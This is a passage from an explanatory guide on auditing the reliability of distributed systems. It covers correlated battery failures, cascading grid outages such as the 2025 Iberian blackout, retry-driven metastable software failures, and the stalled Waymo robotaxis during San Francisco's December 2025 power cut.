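If each of 10,000 batteries delivers 5 kilowatts 90% of the time and nothing otherwise, the fleet delivers 45 megawatts on average, or 4.5 kilowatts per battery. Each battery's variance is 5² × 0.9 × 0.1 = 2.25, so its standard deviation is 1.5 kilowatts.

If the batteries are independent, the fleet's standard deviation is 1.5 × √10,000 = 150 kilowatts, or 0.15 megawatts. If ρ is 0.05, which is too weak a correlation to notice between any two batteries, the expression in brackets is about 501 and the standard deviation is about 22 times as large, or 3.4 megawatts.

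Enrolling more batteries doesn't remove the problem. If batteries respond independently, the standard deviation shrinks relative to the mean as the fleet grows, but with ρ at 0.05 it never falls below about 7.5% of the mean.

The operator can use these numbers to size a reserve. Suppose it has promised 40 megawatts and wants to deliver that on 99 evenings out of 100. If the totals follow a normal curve, the fleet will deliver more than its mean minus 2.33 standard deviations on 99% of evenings. That level is 44.7 megawatts if the batteries are independent, so the operator needs no reserve. If ρ is 0.05, the level is 37.2 megawatts, and the operator needs a reserve of 2.8 megawatts.

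However, totals often don't follow a normal curve when one event can remove many units. Suppose 91% of the batteries in a second fleet respond on 49 evenings out of 50, but on the fiftieth a manufacturer's platform fails and only 43% respond. The average response is still about 90% and ρ is still about 0.05, so the formula gives nearly the same standard deviation. But on 2% of evenings this fleet delivers only about 21.5 megawatts, so the reserve has to be 18.5 megawatts instead of 2.8. An auditor should therefore also look at the worst past events and at the map of what the units share.

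### Estimating the correlation from past events

An auditor can estimate ρ by working backwards from the variation between events. For units that either respond fully or not at all, let *p* be the average fraction that responded and *s²* the variance of that fraction from one event to the next. Then:

*ρ ≈ (Ns² / (p(1 − p)) − 1) / (N − 1)*

For a large fleet this is very close to *s² / (p(1 − p))*.

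Suppose the coordinator called 10,000 batteries on six evenings, and 93%, 91%, 94%, 90%, 92% and 80% of them responded. The last evening was during a heat wave. The average is 90%, *s²* is 0.0026 and ρ is about 0.029. Without that evening, the average is 92%, *s²* is 0.00025 and ρ is about 0.003. Leaving it out would reduce the estimated standard deviation of the fleet's output from about 2.5 megawatts to 0.8.

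Estimates of ρ from quiet days are too low because the shared causes are mostly absent. On a mild evening, one household's router fails and another household opts out, for unrelated reasons. In a heat wave, thousands of homes need more of their own power, batteries may limit their output to avoid overheating, and owners who fear a power cut may keep more charge in reserve. The grid operator is also most likely to need the plant on those evenings.

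An auditor can miss the problem even with a fairly long record. In the fleet with one bad evening in 50, 20 evenings of records have about a two-in-three chance of including no bad evening, and the auditor would then conclude that ρ is close to zero. Six evenings leave even more doubt. If the results in the example came from a normal curve, the 95% confidence interval for ρ would run from about 0.01 to 0.17.

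The auditor should therefore report a range and estimate ρ separately for difficult conditions. If the forecast already allows for the weather, the calculation should use the forecast's errors, because the operator doesn't need a reserve for a drop it expected. Test events can fill gaps in the record. LUMA Energy (2025) proposed a series of them to learn how much its customers' batteries would discharge under different conditions.

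### Measuring delivery against a baseline

All these calculations depend on how much the units delivered, which a meter alone often can't establish. If a home normally uses 3 kilowatts at six o'clock and uses 1 during an event, the programme credits it with 2. The 3 kilowatts are the baseline, an estimate of what the customer would have used without the order. Nobody can observe that figure, so operators usually calculate it from the customer's use on similar days.

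Small errors in the baseline add up when they are all in the same direction. If the baseline is 0.5 kilowatts too high for each of 10,000 homes, the operator will report 5 megawatts that it never delivered, which is a sixth of the total for a plant that promised 30 megawatts. Random errors mostly cancel out. If the errors were independent between homes, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 kilowatts, the error in the total would typically be around 0.05 megawatts.

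An auditor can look for the shared error by applying the baseline method to days without an event. The true reduction on those days is zero, so if the method calculates an average reduction of 5 megawatts, the baseline is too high by 5 megawatts on average. These days should have similar weather to the event days, since a method can be accurate in spring and badly wrong in a heat wave. A stronger check is to leave a random group of customers out of each event and compare their use with everyone else's. The auditor should also look for customers who use extra power on the days that set their baseline, which would increase their payments.

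Batteries have their own meters, but they need a baseline too, because many would have powered the home that evening anyway. The California programme subtracts a fixed 0.074 kilowatts for each kilowatt-hour a battery can store, so a battery that stores 11.5 kilowatt-hours loses about 0.85 kilowatts of credit. If all 7,440 batteries that responded in the hypothetical plant were this size, the plant's 27.9 megawatts of metered output would count as about 21.6 megawatts. A fixed deduction is hard to manipulate, but its accuracy depends on every household using its battery in the same way.

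### Large events in 2025 and 2026

On 29 July 2025, several California aggregators discharged their customers' batteries from 7 to 9 p.m. to test them before the summer peak. Hledik and colleagues report that more than 100,000 participants produced an average of 539 megawatts and that output stayed steady throughout. Their first analysis, *Assessing VPP Performance* (2025), had put the average at 535 megawatts.

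The test is good evidence that a large fleet can hold its output for two hours, but weaker evidence of how much output the event added, because the 539 megawatts are raw output with no baseline subtracted. Hledik and colleagues conclude that most of it was additional because the batteries had behaved very differently the evening before, but one evening is a small sample for comparison. Batteries that produced 539 megawatts must have at least that much rated capacity. If they stored 2.3 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt, as the analysts assume elsewhere, the programme's standard deduction would remove at least 90 megawatts.

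Sunrun and Tesla also had an interest in the result. They commissioned the analysis and supplied its data, and Latitude Media's *Running the numbers on Tesla and Sunrun's massive California VPP test* notes that Sunrun was opposing cuts to the programme's funding. An auditor would want to compare the figures with utility meter readings.

A larger event followed on 9 September 2026, during a heat wave. *Sunrun and Tesla deliver record 580MW to California grid amid heatwave* (Bonner, 2026) reports that about 110,000 Tesla batteries and more than 30,000 from other manufacturers supplied over 580 megawatts. This time the order came from outside the companies, so the event is a better guide to performance under stress than a test on a date they had chosen. But the 580 megawatts were a peak within a three-hour event, so they can't be compared directly with the previous year's 539-megawatt average.

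Sunrun (2026) adds that the fleets could have delivered over 720 megawatts if a separate event the next evening had taken place at the same time. That figure is the sum of the two results and rests on the assumption that neither group of batteries would have performed worse on the other evening.

| Event | Enrolled | Took part | Power ordered | Power measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 29 July 2025 | About 700 MW in the main programme | More than 100,000 customers | Not stated | 539 MW on average |
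| Puerto Rico, 29 September 2025 | 81,004 customers, 498.5 MW | 32,392 customers | Not stated | About 26 MW |
| California, 9 September 2026 | Not stated | About 140,000 batteries | Not stated | Over 580 MW at peak |

None of the published accounts gives the amount of power ordered, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of each order the plant delivered. Puerto Rico's 26 megawatts may have been close to what LUMA expected. An auditor needs the original orders, the list of units that received them, the meter readings and the baseline method for every event in the period.

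Including every event matters because companies are more likely to announce a record than a disappointment. LUMA's regulator requires a monthly report that covers each event, whatever the result. From June to October 2025, LUMA called on its customers' batteries 49 times and used an average of 33 megawatts out of about 500 enrolled, according to the business news site News is my Business. That average is a better guide to an ordinary evening in Puerto Rico than any single event.

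## Checking whether one failure can spread

A reserve sized from past events covers the usual number of missing units, but it may be far too small if the loss of one part overloads the next, or if one setting stops thousands of units at once. Electricity grid operators have faced both problems for decades, and an auditor can borrow many of their methods.

### The N−1 test

Grid operators look for weak points with the N−1 test, where N is the number of elements in the network, such as lines, transformers and generators. Software removes one element from a model of the grid, recalculates how power would flow through the rest and checks whether anything exceeds its limit. It then restores that element and removes the next. The grid passes if it would stay within its limits after losing any one element.

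Suppose line A carries 60 megawatts and line B carries 80, and B may carry no more than 100. If A fails, its power moves to other routes in shares that depend on their electrical properties. In this case, half of it moves to B. Line B then carries 80 + 30 = 110 megawatts, so the grid fails the test, even though both lines are now working and neither is overloaded. The operator can fix this before any line fails by changing which power stations run until B carries no more than 70.

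A line takes time to heat up, so some operators instead tolerate a short overload and plan to reduce the flow before the line gets too hot. An auditor should ask when staff last carried out that plan and how long it took.

Removing one battery at a time from the hypothetical plant would reveal little, so the test should remove shared items on the map, such as the internet provider that serves 1,600 of the 8,000 batteries. Without those 1,600, the other 6,400 would each have to deliver about 4.7 kilowatts to supply 30 megawatts. That is within their 5-kilowatt limit, but a typical battery would reach its owner's reserve after 51 minutes, short of the full hour. The test therefore has to include limits on stored energy as well as power.

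Combinations of failures are much harder to check. A network of 1,000 elements has 1,000 possible single failures, but 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. At one second per calculation, a computer would need 17 minutes for the single failures, nearly six days for the pairs and more than five years for the groups of three. Faster computers provide limited help, because checking groups of four takes about 250 times as much work as checking groups of three.

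An auditor has to choose which combinations of failures to test. Good candidates are failures that could share a cause, such as the loss of two power lines on the same towers, and pairs in which the first failure uses up most of the margin. Another is the failure of a main system and its backup, since a fault in the backup can stay hidden until the main system fails.

A second failure can also occur before anyone has dealt with the first. On 4 July 2025, a broken wire in the Czech Republic caused automatic protection to switch off a 400-kilovolt line. Generation in one part of the system then fell unexpectedly, and the grid was becoming overloaded within a couple of minutes of the first failure, according to *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators. A grid can pass the N−1 test for the line and still be unprepared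 for the drop in generation, so the auditor should check how long operators need to restore a safe margin after each loss.

### Estimating how far failures spread

Since nobody can test every combination, engineers also estimate the size of cascades statistically. The simplest method is a branching model, which treats failures like generations of a family. Suppose a cascade begins with θ failures, and each failure causes λ more on average. The second generation then has θλ failures, the third has θλ², and so on. If λ is below 1, the average total is:

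*θ + θλ + θλ² + … = θ / (1 − λ)*

Five initial failures lead to 10 failures in total when λ is 0.5, 50 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.95. A small rise in λ therefore adds far more failures when λ is already close to 1. At 1 or above, the total has no limit. In a real system, the cascade then tends to continue until no components are left to fail or someone interrupts it.

The average can make a system look safer than it is. If the number of failures that each one causes follows a Poisson distribution, a common choice for counts of random events, the variance of the total is θλ/(1 − λ)³. With five initial failures, the standard deviation is about 4.5 when λ is 0.5 and about 67 when λ is 0.9, more than the average of 50 in the second case. Most cascades then stop well short of the average and a few go far beyond it, so several years of small incidents don't prove that a large one is unlikely.

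*Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation* (Ren and Dobson, 2008) estimates λ from nine years of outages in a power system with about 200 lines, then uses it to predict the distribution of the total number of outages. *Estimating the Propagation and Extent of Cascading Line Outages From Utility Data* (Dobson, 2012) also fits a branching model to a utility's records and predicts how many lines will fail for a given number of initial outages.

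To estimate λ, the analyst groups the outages into cascades, divides each cascade into generations, and divides the number of outages after the first generation by the number of outages that could have caused them. Suppose the records contain 100 initial outages, followed by 30 in the second generation, 9 in the third, 3 in the fourth and none after that. Any of the 142 outages could have caused another, and 42 came after the first generation, so λ is about 42/142, or 0.30. A cascade that reaches every component has to stop, so the estimate of λ can be too low. Dobson, Kim and Wierzbicki (2010), in *Testing Branching Process Estimators of Cascading Failure with Data from a Simulation*, modified the standard estimator to allow for this.

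Outage records usually give times but not causes, so the auditor has to infer which failures belong together. One rule is to start a new cascade after a gap of an hour and a new generation after a gap of a minute. Those gaps may suit power lines, but servers can go through several generations in a second. The rule would also count five lines brought down by a storm in ten minutes as a cascade, even though none of those failures caused another. The auditor should recalculate λ with different gaps, and with storm outages excluded, to see how much it changes. The same model can describe errors spreading between AI agents or servers repeating failed requests, but the auditor has to estimate λ from those systems' own records.

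Other researchers work from the shape of the network alone. They draw it as points and links, remove the best-connected points and count how many others lose their connection. This needs little data, but electricity spreads over every available route, so the loss of one line can overload another far away. *Do Topological Models Provide Good Information about Electricity Infrastructure Vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) compared measures of network shape with a model of power flows for 40 areas of the eastern American grid. The results for individual failures were only mildly correlated, and the paper concluded that shape alone can be misleading.

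Real outages are a better test of any such model. *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Newman and Reynolds-Barredo, 2016) used a utility's historical data to work out the network and locate past cascades on it. An auditor can similarly use a diagram of connections to see where failures might travel, then use loads, limits and past incidents to judge whether they would.

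### One setting on many units

A branching model assumes that one failure leads to another. But thousands of units can also stop together because they share a setting. Germany's solar panels posed this risk.

Europe's grid runs at 50 hertz, and the frequency rises when generation exceeds demand. From the mid-2000s, German rules required small solar installations to disconnect immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. That made sense while solar power was rare, because a few panels switching off would help remove the surplus. But by 2011, at least 9 gigawatts of solar capacity was set to disconnect at that frequency, while the continental grid's reserve for sudden losses was about 3 gigawatts.

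On a sunny day, a modest surplus could therefore have turned into a large shortage within moments. The frequency was unlikely to reach 50.2 hertz in normal operation, but it could in an emergency. In November 2006, the continental grid split into three parts, and the frequency in the north-eastern part rose above 51 hertz.

Engineers removed the danger by changing how the units responded to rising frequency. New installations had to reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose. A German ordinance of July 2012 required a retrofit of roughly 315,000 older installations larger than 10 kilowatts, in stages until the end of 2014. Those that could not reduce their output gradually were set to disconnect at a range of frequencies. If 9 gigawatts were spread evenly between 50.2 and 51.5 hertz, for example, a rise of 0.1 hertz would disconnect only about 0.7 gigawatts.

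The retrofit greatly reduced the risk before a disturbance could trigger the failure, though the smallest installations were exempt. Engineers also found a similar problem at low frequencies. Many other small generators would disconnect at 49.5 hertz, when the grid would most need their power. A second retrofit programme followed in 2015.

All the inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, had complied with the rules. An auditor's map of what the units share should therefore include settings, such as the voltage at which batteries disconnect. It should also include software update times, security certificates that expire on the same date, and the timeout after which a unit stops trying to reach its coordinator.

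High voltage can also be a shared cause of failure. On 18 May 2025, North Macedonia's grid was running above its 420-kilovolt limit, and every transformer between its 400- and 110-kilovolt networks tripped, ENTSO-E (2026) reports. An N−1 test that removed one transformer at a time would not have covered the loss of all of them.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Three weeks earlier, shared settings and a cascade had both contributed to a much larger blackout. High voltage caused mainland Spain and Portugal to lose all power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people were affected. The outage lasted up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. A 49-member expert panel set up by ENTSO-E published its 472-page final report on 20 March 2026.

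The explanation depends on reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating current that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage around it, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded transmission lines supply reactive power. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) explains that voltage therefore tends to be high on sunny days, when local solar panels meet much of the demand and less power travels over the transmission grid.

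Spain relied on conventional power stations to adjust their reactive power as the voltage changed. Several large ones reached the required level less than 75% of the time, and the rules neither specified how they should respond to rapid changes nor penalised them for falling short. Most wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. For example, a solar farm that absorbed 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 megawatts would absorb only 10 while producing 50. A fall in solar output therefore pushed the voltage up.

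Spain's grid also had little margin between a permitted voltage and a mass disconnection. Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt grids between 380 and 420 kilovolts, but Spain allowed up to 435 at times. Generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, so the margin was zero for some plants and 5 kilovolts for others.

In the half hour before the blackout, the grid went through two periods of oscillation, in which power and voltage swung back and forth. The first lasted from 12:03 to 12:08 and mainly affected Spain and Portugal. The second, from 12:19 to 12:22, involved a swing across the continent. Operators calmed both by cutting exports to France and reconnecting lines within Spain, among other measures. These steps followed an agreed procedure, but they also raised the voltage. An auditor who checks an emergency procedure should therefore also check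 its side effects.

Operators could also have used shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. They had disconnected some during the oscillations, when the voltage was low, and staff had to reconnect them by hand. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings. Staff had no time to connect the rest.

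The collapse itself took less than 90 seconds:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, smaller wind and solar units by 208 MW; net demand on local networks rises by about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
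| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20 | The link to Morocco trips |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current line to France, the last link, trips |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. The three main losses grew from 355 to 727 to 928 megawatts, which is the pattern a branching model gives when λ is above 1. They were at most 20 seconds apart, so an analyst who started a new generation only after a one-minute gap would have counted all three as one generation.

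The transformer near Granada connected several solar and wind plants to the grid, so a single protective device disconnected them all. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* adds that the 400-kilovolt grid was at 417.9 kilovolts when the transformer tripped, which is within even the stricter European limit. The protection was responding to the voltage on the transformer's other side, where the plants were connected, so an operator watching only the 400-kilovolt grid would have seen a normal reading.

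The automatic defences in Spain and Portugal worked as designed. They disconnected customers as the frequency fell, because their designers had expected a shortage of generation. However, disconnecting customers also removes equipment that absorbs reactive power, which tends to raise the voltage. In the panel's simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Although some commentators blamed a lack of inertia, the tendency of heavy rotating generators to resist changes in frequency, the simulations showed that much more of it would not have kept the two countries in step with the rest of Europe.

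Grid operators' N−1 calculations had shown the system to be secure all morning, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. It also reports that at least ten of the disconnections broke the requirements. Some plants disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated, or without the required delay. A model in which generators follow the rules can show a secure grid when the real one is not, so an auditor should compare the settings in the model with those on the equipment.

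### What the operators could not see

Neither the national grid operator nor the local network companies could monitor or control most generating units below 1 megawatt, including rooftop solar systems. In the minute before the Granada transformer tripped, net demand on local networks rose by about 317 megawatts. When the panel published its first report in October 2025, it could not say whether the rise came from rooftop solar systems switching off or customers using more power.

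The final report attributes part of the rise to rooftop panels. Data from two inverter manufacturers, which pv magazine says they provided voluntarily, showed that rooftop systems tended to disconnect as the voltage on the transmission grid rose. This is good evidence that small units contributed, but the two manufacturers' customers may not represent all of Spain's panels. The uncertainty also affects the published total of more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation lost before the final collapse. Excluding the 500 megawatts by which large plants reduced their output, the recorded losses add up to about 2.2 gigawatts, and they exceed 2.5 only if nearly all of the 317 megawatts was lost generation too.

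WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* quotes the panel as saying that it could not find the cause of some disconnections, even some large ones, because the plants' owners had no fault recordings. The panel also could not always establish the order of events, because some clocks were not synchronised accurately enough and many events happened very close together. Its list of causes is therefore well supported on why the grid was weak, but less complete on which disconnections triggered others.

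Earlier events had given some warning. In July 2021, the Iberian grid separated from the rest of the continent for about an hour. The *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022), published by ACER, the EU's energy regulation agency, stresses that the system's security depends on keeping generators on local networks connected. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, found that Spain's grid had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits, often causing generators and customers to disconnect. It regards these disconnections as symptoms of a wider problem with voltage control.

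An auditor who searched only for officially classified incidents could have missed these symptoms. Europe's incident scale counts high voltage only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. On the day of the blackout, the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, according to an extract from the final report in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026). The earlier oscillations did not meet the scale's criteria either.

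### The recommendations

The panel recommended that generators adjust their reactive power in response to voltage wherever possible, that shunt reactors switch automatically, and that Spain keep to the European range of 380 to 420 kilovolts. It said grid operators should check the protection settings of power plants, and new rules should require small solar units to stay connected through short periods of high voltage. It also called for emergency defences that respond to rapid changes in voltage as well as frequency.

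One recommendation especially useful for audits is that grid and network operators investigate every unexpected disconnection during normal operation, even if nobody loses power. A plant that disconnects at too low a voltage on a quiet day does little harm, but it reveals a setting that many other plants may share.

The panel also wanted realistic tests, at least every three years, of restarting the grid. After the blackout, several attempts to restore power to parts of Spain from local power stations failed, and those areas had to wait for power from their neighbours. González (2026) reports in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* that Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, has since warned that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process. The panel's recommendations are voluntary, and it has no mandate to monitor whether anyone follows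 them.

### The dispute over responsibility

The panel left the question of blame to national authorities. Experts from two unaffected grid operators led the panel, but its members included one from Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, and three from the CNMC. Their knowledge was useful to the investigation, but both organisations had a stake in its findings.

Red Eléctrica (2025) argues that certain power stations failed to provide the voltage control that the rules required, and that shunt reactors could not have made up for it because they don't adjust continuously. The Spanish government's investigation was more critical of the grid operator. Giorgi (2025), in *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout*, reports that the investigation found planning failures, too little capacity to control voltage, and generators that disconnected prematurely.

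The disagreement is partly about whether Red Eléctrica scheduled too few power stations to control the voltage or whether the ones it scheduled did too little. The panel's findings support part of each case. Some conventional generators fell short of their targets and some plants disconnected too early, but the reactors were slow to operate and the reserves of reactive power were poorly coordinated.

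The rules were also at fault. Three renewable energy associations pointed out that renewable plants were not legally allowed to help control the voltage at the time, pv Europe reported. Spain changed the rule on 12 June 2025, about six weeks after the blackout. According to UKERC, Red Eléctrica had identified the gap and was waiting for the regulator to approve a change. The associations and Red Eléctrica both had reason to emphasise the rules' role, but the panel independently found that the fixed proportion of reactive power had made the voltage less stable.

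The generating companies dispute the case against them. In Europa Press' *Iberdrola recurre la retribución a las redes eléctricas y cuestiona los expedientes* (2026), the head of Iberdrola's Spanish business, Mario Ruiz-Tagle, says that nobody had told him in two years of operation that the company was breaking the voltage rules. He asked for the regulator's data to compare with his own. He also argues that the most serious charges, which concern three nuclear plants that were not running, have nothing to do with the blackout. His complaint does not show that Iberdrola complied, but long before the blackout, regular comparisons of required and delivered reactive power would have shown whether it was falling short.

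The CNMC expected to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported that by early December 2026 the CNMC had calculated the first fines and was preparing to send them to companies accused of minor breaches. Only three cases, including those against Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia, were in the most serious category.

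## Checking for overload and failed recovery

Repairing the part that failed first doesn't always bring a system back. When a server restarts after a minute without power, thousands of programs may all be repeating the requests it missed. If the repeats keep the server too busy to answer, the programs send even more, and the overload continues long after the power has returned. Engineers call this a **metastable failure**, one that continues after its original cause is gone because the system's own reaction keeps it overloaded.

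In this example, the power loss is the trigger and the repeated requests are the sustaining loop. Bronson and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2021, regard the loop as the root cause because many triggers can lead to the same failure. Brooker (2021), an engineer who quotes them on his blog, considers the point uncontroversial. An incident report that recommends only a better power supply therefore leaves the system vulnerable to other triggers.

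Ordinary efficiency measures can leave a system unable to recover from overload. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Adding a cache, which stores recent answers and handles 90% of requests, lets the service accept 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database and overload it. The cache refills only as the database answers requests, so the overload can keep the cache empty.

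Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, then studied one more from inside Twitter. The 22 cases came from 11 organisations and included at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade. Retries, or repeated requests, sustained more than half of the publicly reported failures. Engineers' errors, such as faulty settings and hidden bugs, made up about 45% of the triggers. In more than 55% of cases, staff had to reduce the load directly before the system could recover. Outages most often lasted four to ten hours, though one at IBM lasted over three days. The study predates the Amazon outage of October 2025, during which lease renewal for servers collapsed.

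An auditor can't use these counts to estimate how likely a given system is to fail this way, because companies mostly publish reports on severe outages and some of the reports had too little detail for a firm classification. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes such failures as rare overall but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages.

### How retries multiply load

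Retrying a request makes sense when a message was lost at random, but if the request failed because of overload, retrying does harm by adding more work. The harm multiplies if several layers of software retry separately.

Suppose a coordinator sends an order to a manufacturer's platform, which calls a messaging service, which calls a database. The coordinator, platform and messaging service each try up to three times. If the database keeps failing, one order can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls to it. A fourth such layer would raise the maximum to 81. An auditor has to multiply the attempt limits along the whole path, because a limit of three looks harmless when read alone. If only one layer retries, the maximum stays at three. Teams of AI agents can easily add retry layers, because an agent may repeat a failed tool call while the tool and the coordinating agent also retry.

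Retries can keep a system down even when ordinary demand is within its capacity. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated server that could handle 35 requests per time step and normally received 30. The sender repeated any request that had gone four steps without an answer. A mild surge caused a temporary delay, but after a more severe one the backlog kept growing even though demand had returned to 30, because the server was using its capacity on repeats of requests it had already answered.

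A rough calculation shows where recovery becomes doubtful. If *P* requests are overdue and their senders repeat each one every *T* steps, they add *P/T* requests per step. With capacity *s* and normal demand *r*, the backlog tends to grow when:

*r + P/T > s*, or *P > (s − r)T*

Here the threshold is (35 − 30) × 4 = 20 overdue requests. If normal demand were 34, the threshold would be only four. A system that runs close to capacity can therefore look healthy every day and still be unable to recover from a small disturbance.

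Farahbakhsh and colleagues note that limiting the number of retries doesn't remove the danger. In their example, making each sender wait longer after every failure did remove it, but they prefer serving original requests before retries because this avoids the extra delay.

The queue limit can also affect whether a server recovers from overload. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received five. Senders waited five seconds for an answer and retried up to five times. Demand rose to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then fell back to five. The server recovered with a queue limit of 35, but with a limit of 150 it was still stuck when the simulation ended half an hour later.

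The waiting times may explain this. At 10 requests a second, the last request in a queue of 150 waits 15 seconds, and by then its sender has given up and tried again. The last request in a queue of 35 waits 3.5 seconds, so the answer is still useful. As a first check, an auditor can multiply the handling rate by the timeout, which here is 10 requests a second times 5 seconds, or 50 requests, and ask why any queue is allowed to grow longer than that.

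The map of orders and reports also helps narrow the search. *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in its simplified model, a system can't get stuck in this way without a feedback loop. A system with a loop doesn't always get stuck, since an ordinary queue contains one and still drains. In the paper's retry example, a burst of eight requests clears, but after a burst of ten the queue never empties, because the server handles three requests per round while the senders repeat three.

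### When the coordinator keeps the fleet unstable

A coordinator's own orders can form the sustaining loop. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues analysed an incident at a large, unnamed gaming platform. A program called a cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of servers active. When a server missed its regular reports, the manager put it to sleep and woke an idle one.

Several servers crashed, and the rest became so busy that they missed their reports too. The manager put them to sleep immediately, but their replacements took longer to wake, which left even fewer servers to do the work. Each new group was overloaded in the same way once it woke. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

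The proposed remedy is to delay the order to sleep until the replacements are working. The delay must exceed the time a server takes to wake plus the timeout for a missed report. If waking takes 60 seconds and the timeout is 10, the manager must wait more than 70. Farahbakhsh and colleagues proved that this works in a model where crashed servers eventually return and the overload ends as soon as enough servers are active. Real servers may need time to work through a backlog, so an auditor would still want to see a test.

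### The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025

In San Francisco, the overloaded part of Waymo's robotaxi system was its remote staff. A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. The robotaxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. But sometimes a car sends the remote staff a request to confirm that it may cross, and waits for an answer. The staff advise the car but don't take control of it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

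Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's first account, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a concentrated spike in requests created a backlog. Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Together with the utility's times, reported by Smart Cities Dive, and the mayor's messages, published in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), the filing gives this sequence:

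| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Waymo detects some dark signals; its cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 1:09 p.m. | The main power cut begins |
| About 3 p.m. | The power cut peaks; Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests to remote staff rise well above normal |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor tells Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine |
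| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 8:24 p.m. | The chief executive tells the mayor that all the reported locations are clear |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that the company logged as needing outside help. In over 96% of cases, the car later drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits the remaining 4%. Its summary also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, which averaged about two per car.

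Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as traffic jams, so the total overstates how many stops dark signals caused. The total also doesn't measure severity, because a two-minute stop and a forty-minute stop each count once.

As a result, one ambulance was delayed for 40 minutes and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, according to SFCTA. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. The channel for reporting blocked roads was overloaded, as was the one for helping the cars.

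Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo had declined to disclose its stoppage numbers publicly. Waymo released them three weeks later. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, it said it had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. It would not give the ratio of remote staff to cars or say how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic. An auditor would need both figures, as well as the number of staff on duty that evening.

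### How long a queue outlasts its cause

A calculation with invented numbers shows why an hour's delay in reacting matters. Suppose remote staff can clear 40 requests a minute, but 80 arrive each minute for half an hour. The queue grows by 40 a minute and reaches 1,200 requests by the end. A car that sends a request at that moment will wait 30 minutes for an answer.

Arrivals then fall to 10 a minute, so the queue shrinks by 30 a minute and takes another 40 minutes to clear. If arrivals had fallen to only 35 a minute, clearing it would have taken four hours. If the operator had cut arrivals to 10 a minute after the first five minutes, only 200 requests would have been waiting, and staff would have cleared them in about seven minutes.

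This queue recovers, but slowly. It could become metastable if waiting cars created more requests, for example by blocking other robotaxis. Suppose every 100 waiting cars cause three extra requests a minute. With 1,200 waiting, that adds 36 to the ordinary 10, making 46 a minute. Staff can clear only 40, so the queue keeps growing even though the original surge is over. With fewer than 1,000 cars waiting, it would have drained.

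The published evidence doesn't settle whether San Francisco had such a loop, and ordinary overload is enough to explain the known facts. Robotaxis blocked one another, and Waymo lists congestion among the causes of the stops. But parts of the city were still without power when the company suspended service, so nobody saw what would have happened if the lights had come back while the queue was full.

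### Changes and criticism

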